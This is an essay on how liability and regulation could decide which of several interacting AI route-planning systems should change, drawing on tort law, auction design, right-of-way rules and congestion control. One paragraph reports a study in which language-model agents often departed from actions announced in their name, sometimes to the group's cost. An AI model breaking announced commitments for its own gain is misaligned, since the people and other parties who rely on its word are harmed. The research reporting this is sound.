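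They conclude that this rule produces the right cut-offs, but their proof for simultaneous decisions repeats the mistake about independent conditions. In the example, the rule would make operators too willing to leave. Leaving can only help an operator whose cost is $60 and who expects the other to leave only if its cost is $50 or less. If the other's cost is above $60, leaving saves the first operator $40, since it would otherwise pay the full $100. If the other's cost is below $60, the other has to refund the $60. The same is true for an operator whose cost is $90.

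The rule would also be hard to administer. Courts would have to hear cases in which no harm occurred, decide whether harm would have occurred without the precaution, and put a price on what the operator did.

### When one operator acts first

The expected outcome is better if one operator decides first and the other sees the decision. The second should always leave if the first has stayed, because leaving costs it less than the harm. The first should leave only if its cost is below the second's average of $50. The first therefore leaves half the time, at an average cost of $25, and the second leaves the other half, at an average cost of $50. The average total cost is $37.50, and the harm never occurs.

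Courts have a traditional rule for such cases, last clear chance, which puts the loss on whichever party had the final opportunity to prevent it. The rule goes back to *Davies v Mann* (1842), in which a wagon ran over a donkey whose owner had left it on a road with its front feet tied together. The owner recovered damages because the driver could still have avoided the animal.

In the two-operator example, this rule prevents all the harm, but at an average cost of $50, which is higher than necessary. The first operator never leaves, even if it could do so for $1, because only the second is liable. Cirace (1992) notes in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability* that the first mover has a significant advantage under this rule. An operator that could credibly refuse to change its system would leave the others to adapt. An equal split also averages $50, but the harm occurs 37.5% of the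 time, because the first operator leaves only at $25 or less and the second only at $50 or less.

A refund fixes this by making the first operator, if it stays, reimburse the second for leaving, while the second remains liable for any harm. The second then always leaves if the first stays, and the first leaves whenever its own cost is below the $50 it would expect to refund. The average cost falls to $37.50, and the proof of this version does not depend on the mistaken step. The second operator might inflate its bill, but a flat $50 refund would remove the incentive to do so and lead to the same decisions.

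### Costs above the harm, partial changes and larger groups

These results depend on a simple model, which assumes that leaving never costs more than the harm, so somebody should always leave. On the busier street, by contrast, removing B and C would have cost $5,000 a month more than it saved. The model also assumes that each operator either leaves completely or does nothing, which rules out diverting only the excess vehicles.

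If precautions are very cheap, some duplication may be worth accepting. Cirace argues that when it is unclear who should act and prevention costs little, the efficient level of care is higher than the ordinary legal standard, as with defensive driving. For example, if each operator's cost lay between zero and $10 and the regulator had to give both the same cut-off, the best cut-off would be about $9.10. Both would leave 83% of the time, the harm would occur less than 1% of the time, and the total cost would average about $9.10. If the regulator could tell the operators apart beforehand, naming one would cost only $5 on average.

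With more than two operators, each has more others to rely on to act. Economists study this as the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one person pays to act. Suppose acting costs $50 and each person loses $100 if nobody acts. A person is indifferent between acting and waiting when there is a 50% chance that nobody else will act. With two people, each acts half the time, and nobody acts in 25% of cases. With three, each acts only 29% of the time, and nobody acts in 35% of cases. As *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes, experiments support the prediction that each person acts less often in a larger group, but typically don't find that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. So it may be too pessimistic to expect three operators to do worse than two.

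Unlike the drivers in an accident, operators could tell each other what they plan to do, directly or through their AI agents, but it is hard to know whether to believe such announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games, one of them a volunteer's dilemma. Each agent saw an action announced in its own name and the actions the other players had announced, then chose privately what to do. On average, the models departed from the action announced in their name in 56.6% of scenarios.

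This overstates how unreliable the agents would be in practice. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the agents were not breaking their own promises, and they faced no penalty for changing course. Many of the changes hurt nobody, such as withdrawing when someone else had already volunteered. The agents changed course 72.9% of the time when doing so could benefit them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them but hurt the group. Even so, if A's agent announced that A would leave, B would be unwise to rely on this without a contract or some way to check.

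### Overstating costs and building rigid systems

An operator may also misrepresent its cost, or deliberately raise it. On the original street, leaving would cost A $30,000 a month, B $45,000 and C $60,000. If a regulator asked for these figures and ordered the cheapest system to leave at its operator's expense, A could avoid leaving by claiming $46,000. The regulator would then choose B, and the fix would cost $15,000 a month more than necessary. B would have the same reason to exaggerate. If all three claimed more than $100,000, the regulator would conclude that the harm was not worth stopping.

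Operators sometimes gain by understating their costs rather than exaggerating them. When a regulator uses firms' reported costs to set a pollution tax, firms gain by making cleanup look cheap, because that lowers the tax. Whether a reported cost is likely to be too high or too low depends on what the regulator will do with it.

Deliberate rigidity is harder to deal with because the high cost is real. Suppose A's operator spends an extra $5,000 a month on a design with no setting for avoiding individual streets, which raises its cost of leaving to $50,000. The regulator would then choose B, and A's operator would be $25,000 a month better off. Society would spend $50,000 a month, including the $5,000 wasted on the design, for a fix that could have cost $30,000. An honest auditor would confirm that A was expensive to move but might not be able to tell why, since an operator can have good reasons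 for a simple design or for long contracts that promise customers a particular route.

Some parties can prove that their cost of change is high. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa give the example of ambulances and fire engines, which use signals to tell other drivers to give way. The law controls who may use those signals. Similarly, a large ship can't easily hide its size, which a small boat can't imitate. But Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa warn that such signals lose their value when parties with low costs can copy them. Any AI operator can say that its customers depend on the system exactly as it is, so saying this doesn't prove that its cost is high.

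### Ways to reveal the costs

#### Audited estimates

A regulator could have independent engineers check each estimate and could fine operators that exaggerate, but the fine might have to be very large. A successful lie saves A $30,000 a month. If the engineers catch one lie in five and an operator they catch still has to make the change, lying saves A $24,000 a month on average. To deter A, the fine would have to exceed $120,000 for each month the lie would have covered.

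Honest auditors also make mistakes. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) made 34 comparisons between predictions and results across nine case studies. He found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, although the choice of cases could have affected this. This is some evidence that official estimates are not hopelessly biased, but a modest error could still put A and B in the wrong order.

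Auditors may also estimate the cost of the wrong change. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected vehicle factories to meet a 2004 rule on hazardous air pollutants by installing control equipment in their paint shops. According to the agency's *Retrospective Evaluation of the Costs*, the factories in its sample reformulated their coatings instead. Most of the error in the cost estimates came from that difference in method, not from misjudging the cost of a given method. An auditor who estimated the cost of retraining A's model could similarly miss a cheap change to its settings, and A's operator would have no reason to mention it.

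#### Sealed bids

The city could ask operators how much they would accept to make a change, rather than what it would cost them. Each operator submits a sealed bid, the lowest bidder leaves, and the city pays it the second-lowest bid. If everyone bids honestly, A leaves and receives $45,000.

Each operator does best by bidding its true cost. A can't increase its payment by bidding $40,000, because B's bid sets the price, and if A bid above $45,000, it would lose the contract and its profit of $15,000 a month. B could win by bidding less than $30,000, but it would then receive $30,000 for a change that costs it $45,000. The auction also rewards operators for building systems that are cheap to change, whereas requiring the operator with the cheapest change to make it at its own expense penalizes them.

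The main weakness is that someone other than the three operators has to supply the money. If they split the $45,000 equally, B could reduce its share by lowering its bid, so bidding its true cost would no longer be its best strategy. The same need for outside money arises in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on bargaining. The payments could also attract new operators that send vehicles down the street just to be paid to remove them. Collusion would also be easy with three bidders. B could raise its bid to just under $60,000, and A could share the extra payment with B.

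The auction costs the city much more on the busier street, where two systems have to leave. To give operators no reason to overstate their costs, the city would have to pay each winning operator the highest amount that operator could have bid and still been chosen. That is $55,000 for A and $60,000 for B, the most each could demand as a hold-out, for a total of $115,000. Only $75,000 of that covers real costs and the rest is profit for the operators, but the city would still pay more than the households lose.

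#### Standard costs

The regulator could ignore individual claims and use a published figure for each type of change, such as an amount for each vehicle diverted or each model retrained. An operator then can't gain by lying about its cost, and if it has to bear the cost of a change, it keeps whatever it saves by making the change more cheaply. The flat $50 refund works this way, as do the fixed rebates that the FCC chose for aircraft owners in place of their actual costs.

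However, a regulator using a standard figure may pick the wrong system. At $1,000 a month for each hourly vehicle, leaving would appear to cost A $50,000, B $45,000 and C $20,000. The regulator would choose C, the most expensive of the three to move, and waste $30,000 a month. Including the length of the detours or the number of customers affected could make the figure more accurate, but each addition would give operators something new to manipulate. Standards also go out of date as methods change, as they would have in the paint shops. Outsiders can often observe a system's capability or launch date more easily than any of these costs, so it is tempting to use either one instead.

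## Choosing the most capable system

On the original street, B is the most capable system, and a regulator could identify it without seeing anyone's accounts. But a rule that picks "the most capable system" has to specify which ability counts. A system may be good at changing its own behaviour, or its operator may be good at weighing costs against risks or have plenty of money. If B's software is the best at finding other routes, C's operator has the best traffic data, and A's operator is the richest, then each system is the most capable in one sense.

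### Systems that can get out of the way

Ships follow a rule based on the first kind of capability. Under the international collision regulations, quoted in Nautical Know How's *Rule 18*, a vessel under engine power must keep out of the way of sailing vessels, vessels that are fishing, and vessels that cannot manoeuvre properly. A sailing vessel must keep out of the way of the last two groups, and a separate rule covers encounters between sailing vessels.

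The regulations recognise two kinds of vessel that cannot manoeuvre properly (NOAA, 2022). A vessel "not under command" has lost the ability to manoeuvre through some exceptional circumstance, such as engine failure. A vessel "restricted in her ability to maneuver" is doing work that limits its movement, such as laying a cable. Neither can keep out of another vessel's way, so the duty goes to a vessel that can. The duty therefore depends on what each vessel can do at that moment. A motor ship normally gives way to a fishing boat, but if the ship's engine fails, the fishing boat has to avoid the ship.

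The fishing boat has to do this only "so far as possible", because its nets may limit its movement. Professional Mariner's *Rule 18* points out that this wording leaves lawyers room to argue after a collision. Limiting a duty makes sense when a party has limited ability to act, but it also makes the duty harder to enforce.

Pilots in the United States follow a similar order. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, an aircraft in distress has the right of way over all others. After that, balloons have priority over every other category, and gliders have priority over powered aircraft. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that the less manoeuvrable aircraft has the right of way. Two similar aeroplanes can't be ranked by capability, so when their paths converge, the one on the other's right has priority. This rule is arbitrary, but both pilots can apply it immediately.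 Two operators running the same AI model would need a similar tie-breaker.

In March 2021, SpaceX accepted a duty of this kind for its Starlink satellites, which can steer themselves away from other objects. SpaceNews reported that the company agreed to move any that came close to the International Space Station or another NASA spacecraft. Under the *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* (2021), NASA agreed to hold its planned course. If both spacecraft moved, they might move into each other, so a second maneuver would be dangerous as well as wasteful.

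The agreement, which involved no payment by either side, also covered satellites that might be unable to move out of the way. SpaceX agreed to report any satellite that had lost the ability to manoeuvre, in which case NASA might have to move its own spacecraft instead. SpaceX would also choose launch times that kept new satellites clear of NASA's spacecraft until the satellites' automatic avoidance was fully available.

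These rules work because the parties know them in advance and can tell who has to move. A sailor can see another boat's sails, and a vessel not under command shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day. SpaceX posts its satellites' status on a website that other operators use. Nobody has to work out, in the minutes before a collision, whose voyage is worth more. Giving way is also usually a small burden, since a ship that alters course may lose only a few minutes.

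Route-planning systems have nothing like a sail to show others that they are less able to change course. Their operators could publish a notice whenever a system was unable to reroute its vehicles, but other operators would need a way to verify it.

#### Drones and crewed aircraft

These conditions are harder to meet when drones share the sky with crewed aircraft. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, crewed aircraft have always had absolute right of way in the US airspace system. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to change this for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, which would have "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft" (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, 2026).

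There are large exceptions. A drone would still have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position electronically or is using an airport or heliport. It would also have to give way in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas.

The FAA's proposal gives the duty to avoid a collision to the side more able to do so, but only up to a point. A drone can avoid an aircraft whose position it receives, so it would have to. Outside the busiest areas, the FAA would not require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and the pilots of those aircraft would have to give way instead. But a pilot may be unable to spot a small drone in time. If neither side can detect the other, giving one of them the duty will not prevent a collision.

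More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments the FAA counted discussed right of way. Some warned that a rule that varied by area would confuse pilots. AOPA wants to keep the right-of-way order based on manoeuvrability and the shared duty to look out for other aircraft. It objects that the FAA would excuse drones from carrying detection equipment because the equipment is expensive, and would shift the burden to pilots. More than 17,000 US aircraft cannot use the standard transmitter because they have no electrical system, though portable devices may become an alternative.

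The drone industry would prefer every aircraft to broadcast its position. The FAA considered requiring the standard transmitter for crewed flights below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost. So the dispute is partly about which side should buy equipment, and comparing their present abilities can't settle that. Drones that can't detect non-broadcasting aircraft today could do so with better sensors, and those aircraft could be fitted with transmitters.

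The FAA has not yet settled the matter. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version of the Part 108 rule had been under government review since 10 July. The FAA is legally required to issue it by 7 December.

### Operators that can weigh costs and risks

The second kind of capability belongs to the operator. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed a test based on it. A court would ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm and act on that comparison. Under the Learned Hand test, the court makes the comparison itself. The party chosen by the proposed test would bear the loss even if it had behaved reasonably, so it would have good reason to take the precautions that were worth their cost and skip the rest.

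They argue that this question is usually easier for a court to answer. The court has to find out who knew more about the risk and who had alternatives, but it doesn't have to put a price on every precaution.

One of their examples is a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning is little help to users who can't tell whether they are the one in a million. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or a way to identify the people at risk, so it should bear the loss. If the product is a cosmetic that comes with a reliable test for the danger, users are probably in a better position to decide, because they can switch to another brand. If it is the only drug that will save the user's life, the manufacturer is again in the better position, because even a user who knows the risk has no real alternative.

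In the street example, this test might select C, because its operator has the best traffic data. A court could make C's operator liable for the households' $100,000 a month without working out what anyone should do. C's operator would then do best to pay A to leave, as it did when a court ordered C to end the harm. The court would therefore bring about the cheapest fix without knowing any of the costs.

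But if C's operator could not reach a deal with A, C would leave, which would cost twice as much as moving A. Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledge in a footnote that the party best placed to weigh the costs is not always best placed to act. In such cases a court has to compare the parties' advantages, which makes the test less simple than it first appears.

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, builds on this test for AI. A doctor, driver or loan officer who uses an AI system often looks like the cheapest cost avoider because they made the last decision before the harm. Segal argues that these users usually lack control over the risks built into the system, and that liability should instead fall on the "best algorithmic risk governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and manage those risks across the whole system. The signs of such a party include control over the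 training data, model design and monitoring tools, and the ability to see risks across a whole population of users.

The last of these is the most useful for interaction harms. A developer may see an error that recurs in one case out of a thousand, which a doctor who sees one patient at a time might miss. Similarly, someone who can see all the traffic on the street can spot a problem that doesn't show up in A's own records.

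The other signs, like Herbosch's argument about developers, are more useful for choosing between a developer and its users than for choosing among A, B and C. The city, which runs none of the systems, might have the best view of the whole street.

The title also exaggerates the break with the older idea. Calabresi and Hirschoff described their own test as a search for the cheapest cost avoider, a term they took to include the ability to weigh costs and risks. Segal's proposal can be read as a guide to finding that party when AI is involved.

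### Operators that can afford to pay

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) would consider each party's resources to remedy harm afterwards, as well as its ability to prevent harm beforehand, when allocating liability. Many companies and people may be involved in one AI agent, including those who design its parts, deploy it and use it. If the law divided liability among them by fault, each could blame the agent's autonomy, and an operator could reduce its liability by controlling its agent less. Evidence of a party's ability and resources would include its access to safety-test results, its power to alter the agent, and its technical and financial resources.

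The two criteria can favour different parties. The operator with the most money may run a system that is very expensive to change, while a small company could easily change its own system but could not compensate the victims.

Still, money can affect prevention as well as compensation. Suppose a small operator's system has a 50% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, and preventing it would cost $30,000. The expected harm is $100,000, so the precaution is well worth taking. But an operator with only $40,000 can lose no more than that, so doing nothing costs it $20,000 on average, and it has no financial reason to spend the $30,000. An operator that could pay the full $200,000 would take the precaution.

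In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems because, of the parties the law can actually deter, they can prevent these injuries at the lowest cost. Consumers misjudge the risks, and their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using dangerous AI products. If the companies pay, they can include the cost of insurance in their prices.

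These are good reasons to make sure somebody can pay, but not to change the richest operator's system. If A, B and C can all cover the harm, it doesn't matter that one of them could cover it ten times over. If the system that is cheapest to change belongs to a poor operator, the law could require that operator to carry insurance, or a richer operator could pay for the change.

### When the capable system is expensive to change

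B's software may be the best at finding other routes, but B's customers may also pay extra for punctual deliveries, so a detour costs them more than it costs A's customers. That would explain why moving B costs $45,000 a month and moving A costs only $30,000. Choosing B because it is more capable would waste $15,000 a month. A very capable general-purpose model can also have many more uses to retest after a change than a simple program.

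The rules at sea allow for this problem. An engine is a good sign that a vessel can easily avoid others in open water, but a poor one in a narrow channel, where a large ship may have no room to turn however powerful its engine. Rule 9 therefore forbids sailing boats and small craft from impeding a vessel that can safely navigate only within the channel, and it overrides Rule 18 where the two conflict.

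### A tax on capability

A duty that always falls on the most capable system also discourages operators from improving their systems. Suppose C is the most capable system, and B's operator is considering an upgrade that would be worth $20,000 a month but move B ahead of C. If the most capable system has to leave the street at its operator's expense, the upgrade would cost B's operator $45,000 a month, for a net loss of $25,000. The operator would do better to keep the worse software or hide how good the new version was.

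Kolt sees a similar danger in holding specialised AI agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialised agents, leaving them to companies with fewer resources, whose agents would be less reliable and less safe. In *Automatorts*, a preliminary paper on self-driving car accidents, Talley (2019) warns that liability rules could slow the adoption of these cars. Under strict liability, the owner or maker of a self-driving car pays even for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Human drivers are normally liable only if they were negligent, so people might keep driving themselves even where a self-driving car would be safer.

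How serious this is depends on how the burden compares with the value of the ability. Few people would give up an engine to gain the right of way over motorboats, because an engine is worth far more to them than avoiding an occasional change of course. SpaceX needs manoeuvrable satellites anyway, and in return for moving them it gets regular collision data and NASA's promise to hold course. A duty to leave a profitable street permanently is a much heavier burden.

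The rule can also reward an ability instead of placing a burden on it. Under the FAA's drone proposal, a pilot who installs a transmitter gains the right of way in places where aircraft that don't transmit would have to yield. AI operators could similarly get priority if they make their systems' behaviour easy for others to detect and predict, though this would favour operators who could afford the equipment.

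### Carelessness around capable systems

People may take less care if they expect a capable system to compensate for their mistakes. Talley imagines a pedestrian who recognises a self-driving car and steps out carelessly, assuming it will stop. If the car's maker had to pay however the pedestrian behaved, the pedestrian would have less reason to be careful. This argument is theoretical, and fear of injury would still restrain most people.

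Relying on the car could also be a mistake. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Talley notes that the car had one lidar unit, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, while earlier test cars had seven. A passer-by could see that a car was self-driving but would have had little idea how much it could detect. Advertised abilities can be misleading too. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones with what the company called "a best-in-class perception system" hit the same construction crane in Arizona, according to AOPA. Amazon said it had found no fault in the drones or their technology.

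Companies have less reason than pedestrians to be careful, because their own safety isn't at stake. Suppose B had to keep traffic on the street within 100 vehicles an hour, whatever A and C did. A and C send 70 between them, so B could still send 30 of its 45. But A and C could then add 30 more and keep the revenue, while B would have to remove all its remaining vehicles and bear the cost.

One remedy is to leave some duty with everyone else. At sea, the vessel with the right of way must normally hold its course and speed, but it must act if the other vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. Talley finds that several liability rules for the makers of self-driving cars can work if people around the cars must also take reasonable care. A careless pedestrian would then recover reduced damages or none. On the street, a cap on A's and C's traffic would serve the same purpose.

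A right-of-way rule is workable when people can recognise the capable system, but that can also make the rule easier to exploit. Talley points out that a visible sensor on a car's roof may tempt pedestrians to take advantage of the car, but also lets the law set a specific standard of care for people near such cars. That standard might be higher or lower than the one near ordinary cars, depending on the situation.

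### When capability contributes to the harm

The capability that lets a system help easily can also be part of the problem. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using the prices of allergy medicines at five online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices every hour, while others did so only daily or weekly. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones' prices and generally charged less for the same products. But in Brown and MacKay's model, this difference in speed can raise prices at faster and slower sellers alike, without any agreement between them.

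For example, two sellers with no costs might each sell 84 − 3*p* + 2*r* units a day, where *p* is the seller's own price in dollars and *r* is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $21 and earn $1,323 a day.

Now suppose one seller is slow and the other can respond immediately. The fast seller's best response to a price of *r* is 14 + *r*/3. The slow seller knows that its rival will follow any price cut, so a cut wins fewer customers than before. It does best by charging $24, and the fast seller responds with $22. The slow seller's profit rises to $1,344 and the fast seller's to $1,452. Customers of both sellers pay more.

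Making the fast seller set its price at the same time as its rival would return both prices to $21. The reason for choosing the fast seller is that its speed helps create the harm and it gains $129 a day from that harm, while its rival gains only $21. This reason doesn't depend on how easily it can adapt. But the fast seller isn't automatically the right one to change. If its speed also helps it avoid running out of stock, slowing it down could be expensive, and limiting how it responds to its rival's prices might be better.

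### When capability is a good guide to cost

Capability can serve as a proxy for low cost only if it means the ability that the fix requires. If a street has too many vehicles, the relevant ability is sending them elsewhere without much loss to customers. A high score on a general intelligence test or a large bank balance is little evidence of that ability. The regulator must also be able to verify the ability, and the operator must not be able to escape the duty by cheaply hiding or removing that ability.

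If those conditions hold, the regulator can compare the cost of choosing wrongly with the cost of investigating. Let *q* be the chance that the most capable system is not the cheapest to change, *d* the average extra cost per month when it isn't, *n* the number of months the change will last, and *K* the cost of finding out what each change would really cost. Going by capability is the better choice if

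*q* × *d* × *n* < *K*.

Suppose an accurate investigation would cost $60,000, and changing the wrong system would waste $15,000 a month for a year. If similar cases suggest that choosing the most capable system is wrong one time in five, relying on that rule wastes $36,000 on average, which is less than the investigation would cost. If the rule is wrong half the time, the expected waste is $90,000, and the regulator should investigate. For a collision between two ships, *n* is a few minutes, which leaves no time to investigate, so a rough rule works well there.

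The regulator can also use capability to decide which system changes first while it investigates. If B left the street for a month and the investigation then showed that keeping A away was cheaper, B could return and A could stay away for the other eleven months. Including the $60,000 investigation, the year would cost $435,000, compared with $540,000 if B stayed away all year. This works only if B can leave and return without large one-off costs. If B's operator had to retrain its model to leave, the temporary arrangement could easily cost more than it saved.

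## Choosing the most recently deployed system

On the original street, A and B are the incumbents, which were operating first, and C is the newcomer, whose arrival completed the harmful combination. Many people would think it obvious that C should go.

Courts have long heard this argument, which lawyers call "coming to the nuisance". It favours whoever was there first. *Coming to the Nuisance* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2003) describes a 1993 Australian case in which a legal brothel complained about a nearby children's dance studio. The brothel alleged that students kept ringing its doorbell and stealing candy from its front office, and that their presence drove clients away. The judge ruled for the brothel because it had opened long before the studio.

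### The case for making the newcomer adapt

The operator of a new system can look at what is already there. C's operator could have counted the traffic before launch and seen that the street had room for five more vehicles an hour, whereas A's operator could not have designed its system around C, which did not exist yet.

Adapting early is also cheaper. Whitney's lecture notes, *Economics 357*, base the newcomer's duty on sunk costs, since relocating is easier before building than after. Suppose C's operator could have limited its system to five vehicles an hour at the design stage for $10,000 a month, because its customers had not yet signed contracts that depended on the street. That would have been cheaper than moving A now for $30,000.

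Users of the older systems also have more to lose. A pharmacy that has relied on A's routes for years to promise noon deliveries would have to rearrange its business if A changed, while C's customers have had little time to build anything around C. An engineer estimating the cost of changing A could easily miss the disruption to its users.

Finally, going by launch dates is simple. Whitney uses coming to the nuisance as an example of a "bright line" rule, which is predictable and cheap to apply, but adds that modern American courts mostly reject it. The English judges who decided *Sturges v Bridgman* also rejected it, even though the confectioner had been using his mortars long before the doctor arrived.

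### Costs over time, and the race to be first

*First Come, First Served* (Wittman, 1980) argues that total costs over time should determine which party changes, regardless of who arrived first. Assessing those costs includes considering what each party could have done before the other arrived, which may favour either one.

For example, an operator might be able to spend $10,000 at the design stage on a setting that limits its traffic on any street. Without that setting, a newcomer would have to spend $60,000 to avoid the traffic. If there is an even chance that a newcomer will arrive, the setting avoids an average of $30,000 in later spending, and it is worth including whenever the chance is above one in six. But an operator who knows that newcomers must always adapt has no reason to include it.

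Wittman's other objection is that a first-comer's right encourages companies to race to be first. Suppose two companies plan to use a street with room for only one of them, and the second to launch must stay away, which would cost it $45,000 a month. Being first is then worth $540,000 over a year. Either company would spend nearly that much to launch a day before the other, and the easiest way for an AI developer to launch sooner may be to test less.

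Land rushes show how people respond to such a prize. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* used data on more than 73,000 homestead claims from five rushes and a lottery. It found that settlers raced faster when the land was better or racing was cheaper. Pitchford and Snyder point out that rewarding latecomers instead gives people a reason to delay.

### How protection affects what incumbents build

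Pitchford and Snyder focus mainly on a distortion that arises even if no company races to be first. The first company must decide how much to invest before it knows who will come next, so it cannot negotiate with them. Once the newcomer arrives, the two can easily bargain over everything still undecided, but the first investment is already fixed and affects the bargain.

In their model, each party gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of the gains from making one. If they share those gains equally, an extra dollar of early investment is worth this much to the incumbent:

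½Δ*S* + ½Δ*F* − ½Δ*N*

Here Δ*S* is what the dollar adds to the best result the two can achieve together. Δ*F* is what it adds to the incumbent's position if talks fail, and Δ*N* is what it adds to the newcomer's. From society's point of view, the dollar is worth spending only if Δ*S* is at least $1.

Suppose an extra dollar spent on A's fleet would add only 80 cents to the joint result, because A will have to cut the fleet back when a newcomer arrives. If A has the right to carry on as before, the same dollar might add $1.40 to what A would earn without a deal, and nothing to what the newcomer would earn without one. A then gains half of each amount, 40 + 70 = 110 cents, so it spends the dollar. The larger fleet is wasteful, but A can charge the newcomer more for shrinking it.

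If the newcomer can dictate how much traffic A sends, A invests too little. A dollar that would add $1.20 to the joint result might add only 60 cents to what A would earn without a deal. The dollar would be worth 90 cents to A, because the newcomer could capture the other 30 cents of the return, so A would not spend it.

Pitchford and Snyder find that only one of the arrangements they compare reliably leads to the right investment. Under that arrangement, the incumbent can continue but has to compensate the newcomer for the harm, so it counts the newcomer's losses as its own. If a court doesn't have enough information to calculate that compensation, Pitchford and Snyder would favour whichever party contributes much more to the joint result. They find no general answer if the contributions are similar.

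*Coming to the Nuisance* (Innes 2009), a later paper with the same main title, reached a different conclusion by assuming that the newcomer can settle elsewhere and the incumbent can move away. The best rule is then to compensate the incumbent in full, which fits *Spur v. Del Webb* (1972), where the newcomer had to pay for the incumbent's move. Giving the rights to newcomers attracts too many of them to places where they will be in conflict, while letting incumbents block newcomers discourages harmful businesses from moving to places where they would do less damage.

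The disagreement is largely about which decision the law needs to influence. If a route-planning system can easily serve other streets, the newcomer's choice of street probably matters more. The incumbent's investment may matter more if an operator has to commit to an expensive design years before anyone knows which other systems it will run alongside. Both models leave out people like the households, who lose money because of a conflict between other parties.

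### A newcomer rule for internet traffic

Network engineers have had to decide how far new software should have to accommodate the software already running. Computers that share a network link each use a congestion-control algorithm to set how fast they send data. If they send too much, the link drops data or delays it for everybody. An aggressive new algorithm can therefore slow down traffic that uses an older one.

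In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, updated its criteria for judging new congestion control algorithms. The guidelines, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst, require evaluators to run a new algorithm in competition with the standard ones. The evaluation should cover added delay and lost data as well as speed, and must check whether the new algorithm could completely starve other traffic. Under the guidelines, experimental algorithms should not be the default, and operators should use them only while actively measuring them and where they can switch them off.

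The guidelines don't require a newcomer to be exactly as gentle as the older algorithms, and they set no numerical limit on harm. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, proposed a limit based on what users already tolerate: a new algorithm may do no more harm to an old one than the old one does to itself. For a measure such as speed, where more is better, they define harm as

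(*x* − *y*)/*x*,

where *x* is the old algorithm's performance alone and *y* is its performance with a competitor.

Suppose a transfer using the old algorithm gets 100 megabits a second when it has the link to itself. Two such transfers get 50 each, so each harms the other by 0.5. A new algorithm fails if it leaves the old one with 40, a harm of 0.6, and passes if it leaves 55, a harm of 0.45. The new algorithm's own speed doesn't affect the result. A common fairness index gives the same score of 0.61 whether the new algorithm gets 90 and the old one 10, or the reverse, although only the first would bother existing users.

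The limit is harder to set if the old algorithm already treats its own users unequally. Ware and colleagues imagine an algorithm that gives large transfers 75% of a link and small ones 25%. A strict version of their test would never let a small transfer using a new algorithm take more than 25% of the link from a large one. They prefer a version that lets the new transfer do as much harm as either of the old transfers does to the other. The small transfer could then take up to 75%, which allows a new algorithm to improve on the old one's unequal split.

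Under this test, an incumbent algorithm loses its protection when it falls out of use, and newcomers then have to be compatible with whatever replaced it. Ware and colleagues leave open how widely people must use an algorithm before it deserves protection. The test also takes more work than a fairness index because calculating harm requires more experimental data, as Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022) note in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*.

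#### How well the rule works

The IETF cannot stop anyone from deploying an algorithm before seeking its approval. CUBIC, an algorithm described in a 2008 paper, became the default in Linux and was used for a significant share of internet connections before its designers submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015. Google's BBR also came into wide use without IETF approval. Its first version caused persistent data loss when several BBR transfers shared a link with little buffer space, a problem Google had to fix in later versions.

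Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, measured the harm more closely. In one test, three short transfers using the first version of BBR reduced the amount of data a long CUBIC transfer could download by 53%, compared with 26% when the short transfers used CUBIC, the incumbent. The third version of BBR, which all of Google's sites were using by 2025, generally coexists much better with CUBIC, but the researchers found no improvement in some conditions. The IETF currently requires better coexistence with CUBIC before it will standardise that version.

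Tests like these could also help AI developers before a launch. The researchers' search program looks for the conditions under which two algorithms interact worst. With 300 experiments, it found levels of harm similar to those from a systematic sweep of 3,500.

However, a newcomer can only adapt to systems it can observe. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that many widely used algorithms for live video and calls have incomplete public specifications, so designers have to rely on experiments where possible. AI companies rarely publish enough about their systems for a competitor to predict how those systems will react, which weakens the claim that the newcomer is always well placed to adapt.

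If a regulator applied the harm test to the street, C would probably pass. An extra 20 vehicles an hour from A would also have raised traffic to 115 and cost the households $100,000 a month, so C does no more harm than the same number of A's vehicles would. The test works well for identifying a newcomer that behaves worse than the incumbents, such as one whose vehicles are twice as noisy. But the street is short of room, and the test doesn't determine who should have that room.

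### The cost of sparing incumbents

Environmental law provides an example of much stricter rules for newcomers. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set national standards for new industrial plants but left most existing ones to state rules, which were often looser. In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the economist Robert Stavins explains the appeal of this approach. Fitting pollution controls to a new plant is usually cheaper than adding them to an old one, and changing the rules for existing plants seems unfair. Strict rules for new plants also face less lobbying, because plants that nobody has planned yet have no owners to object.

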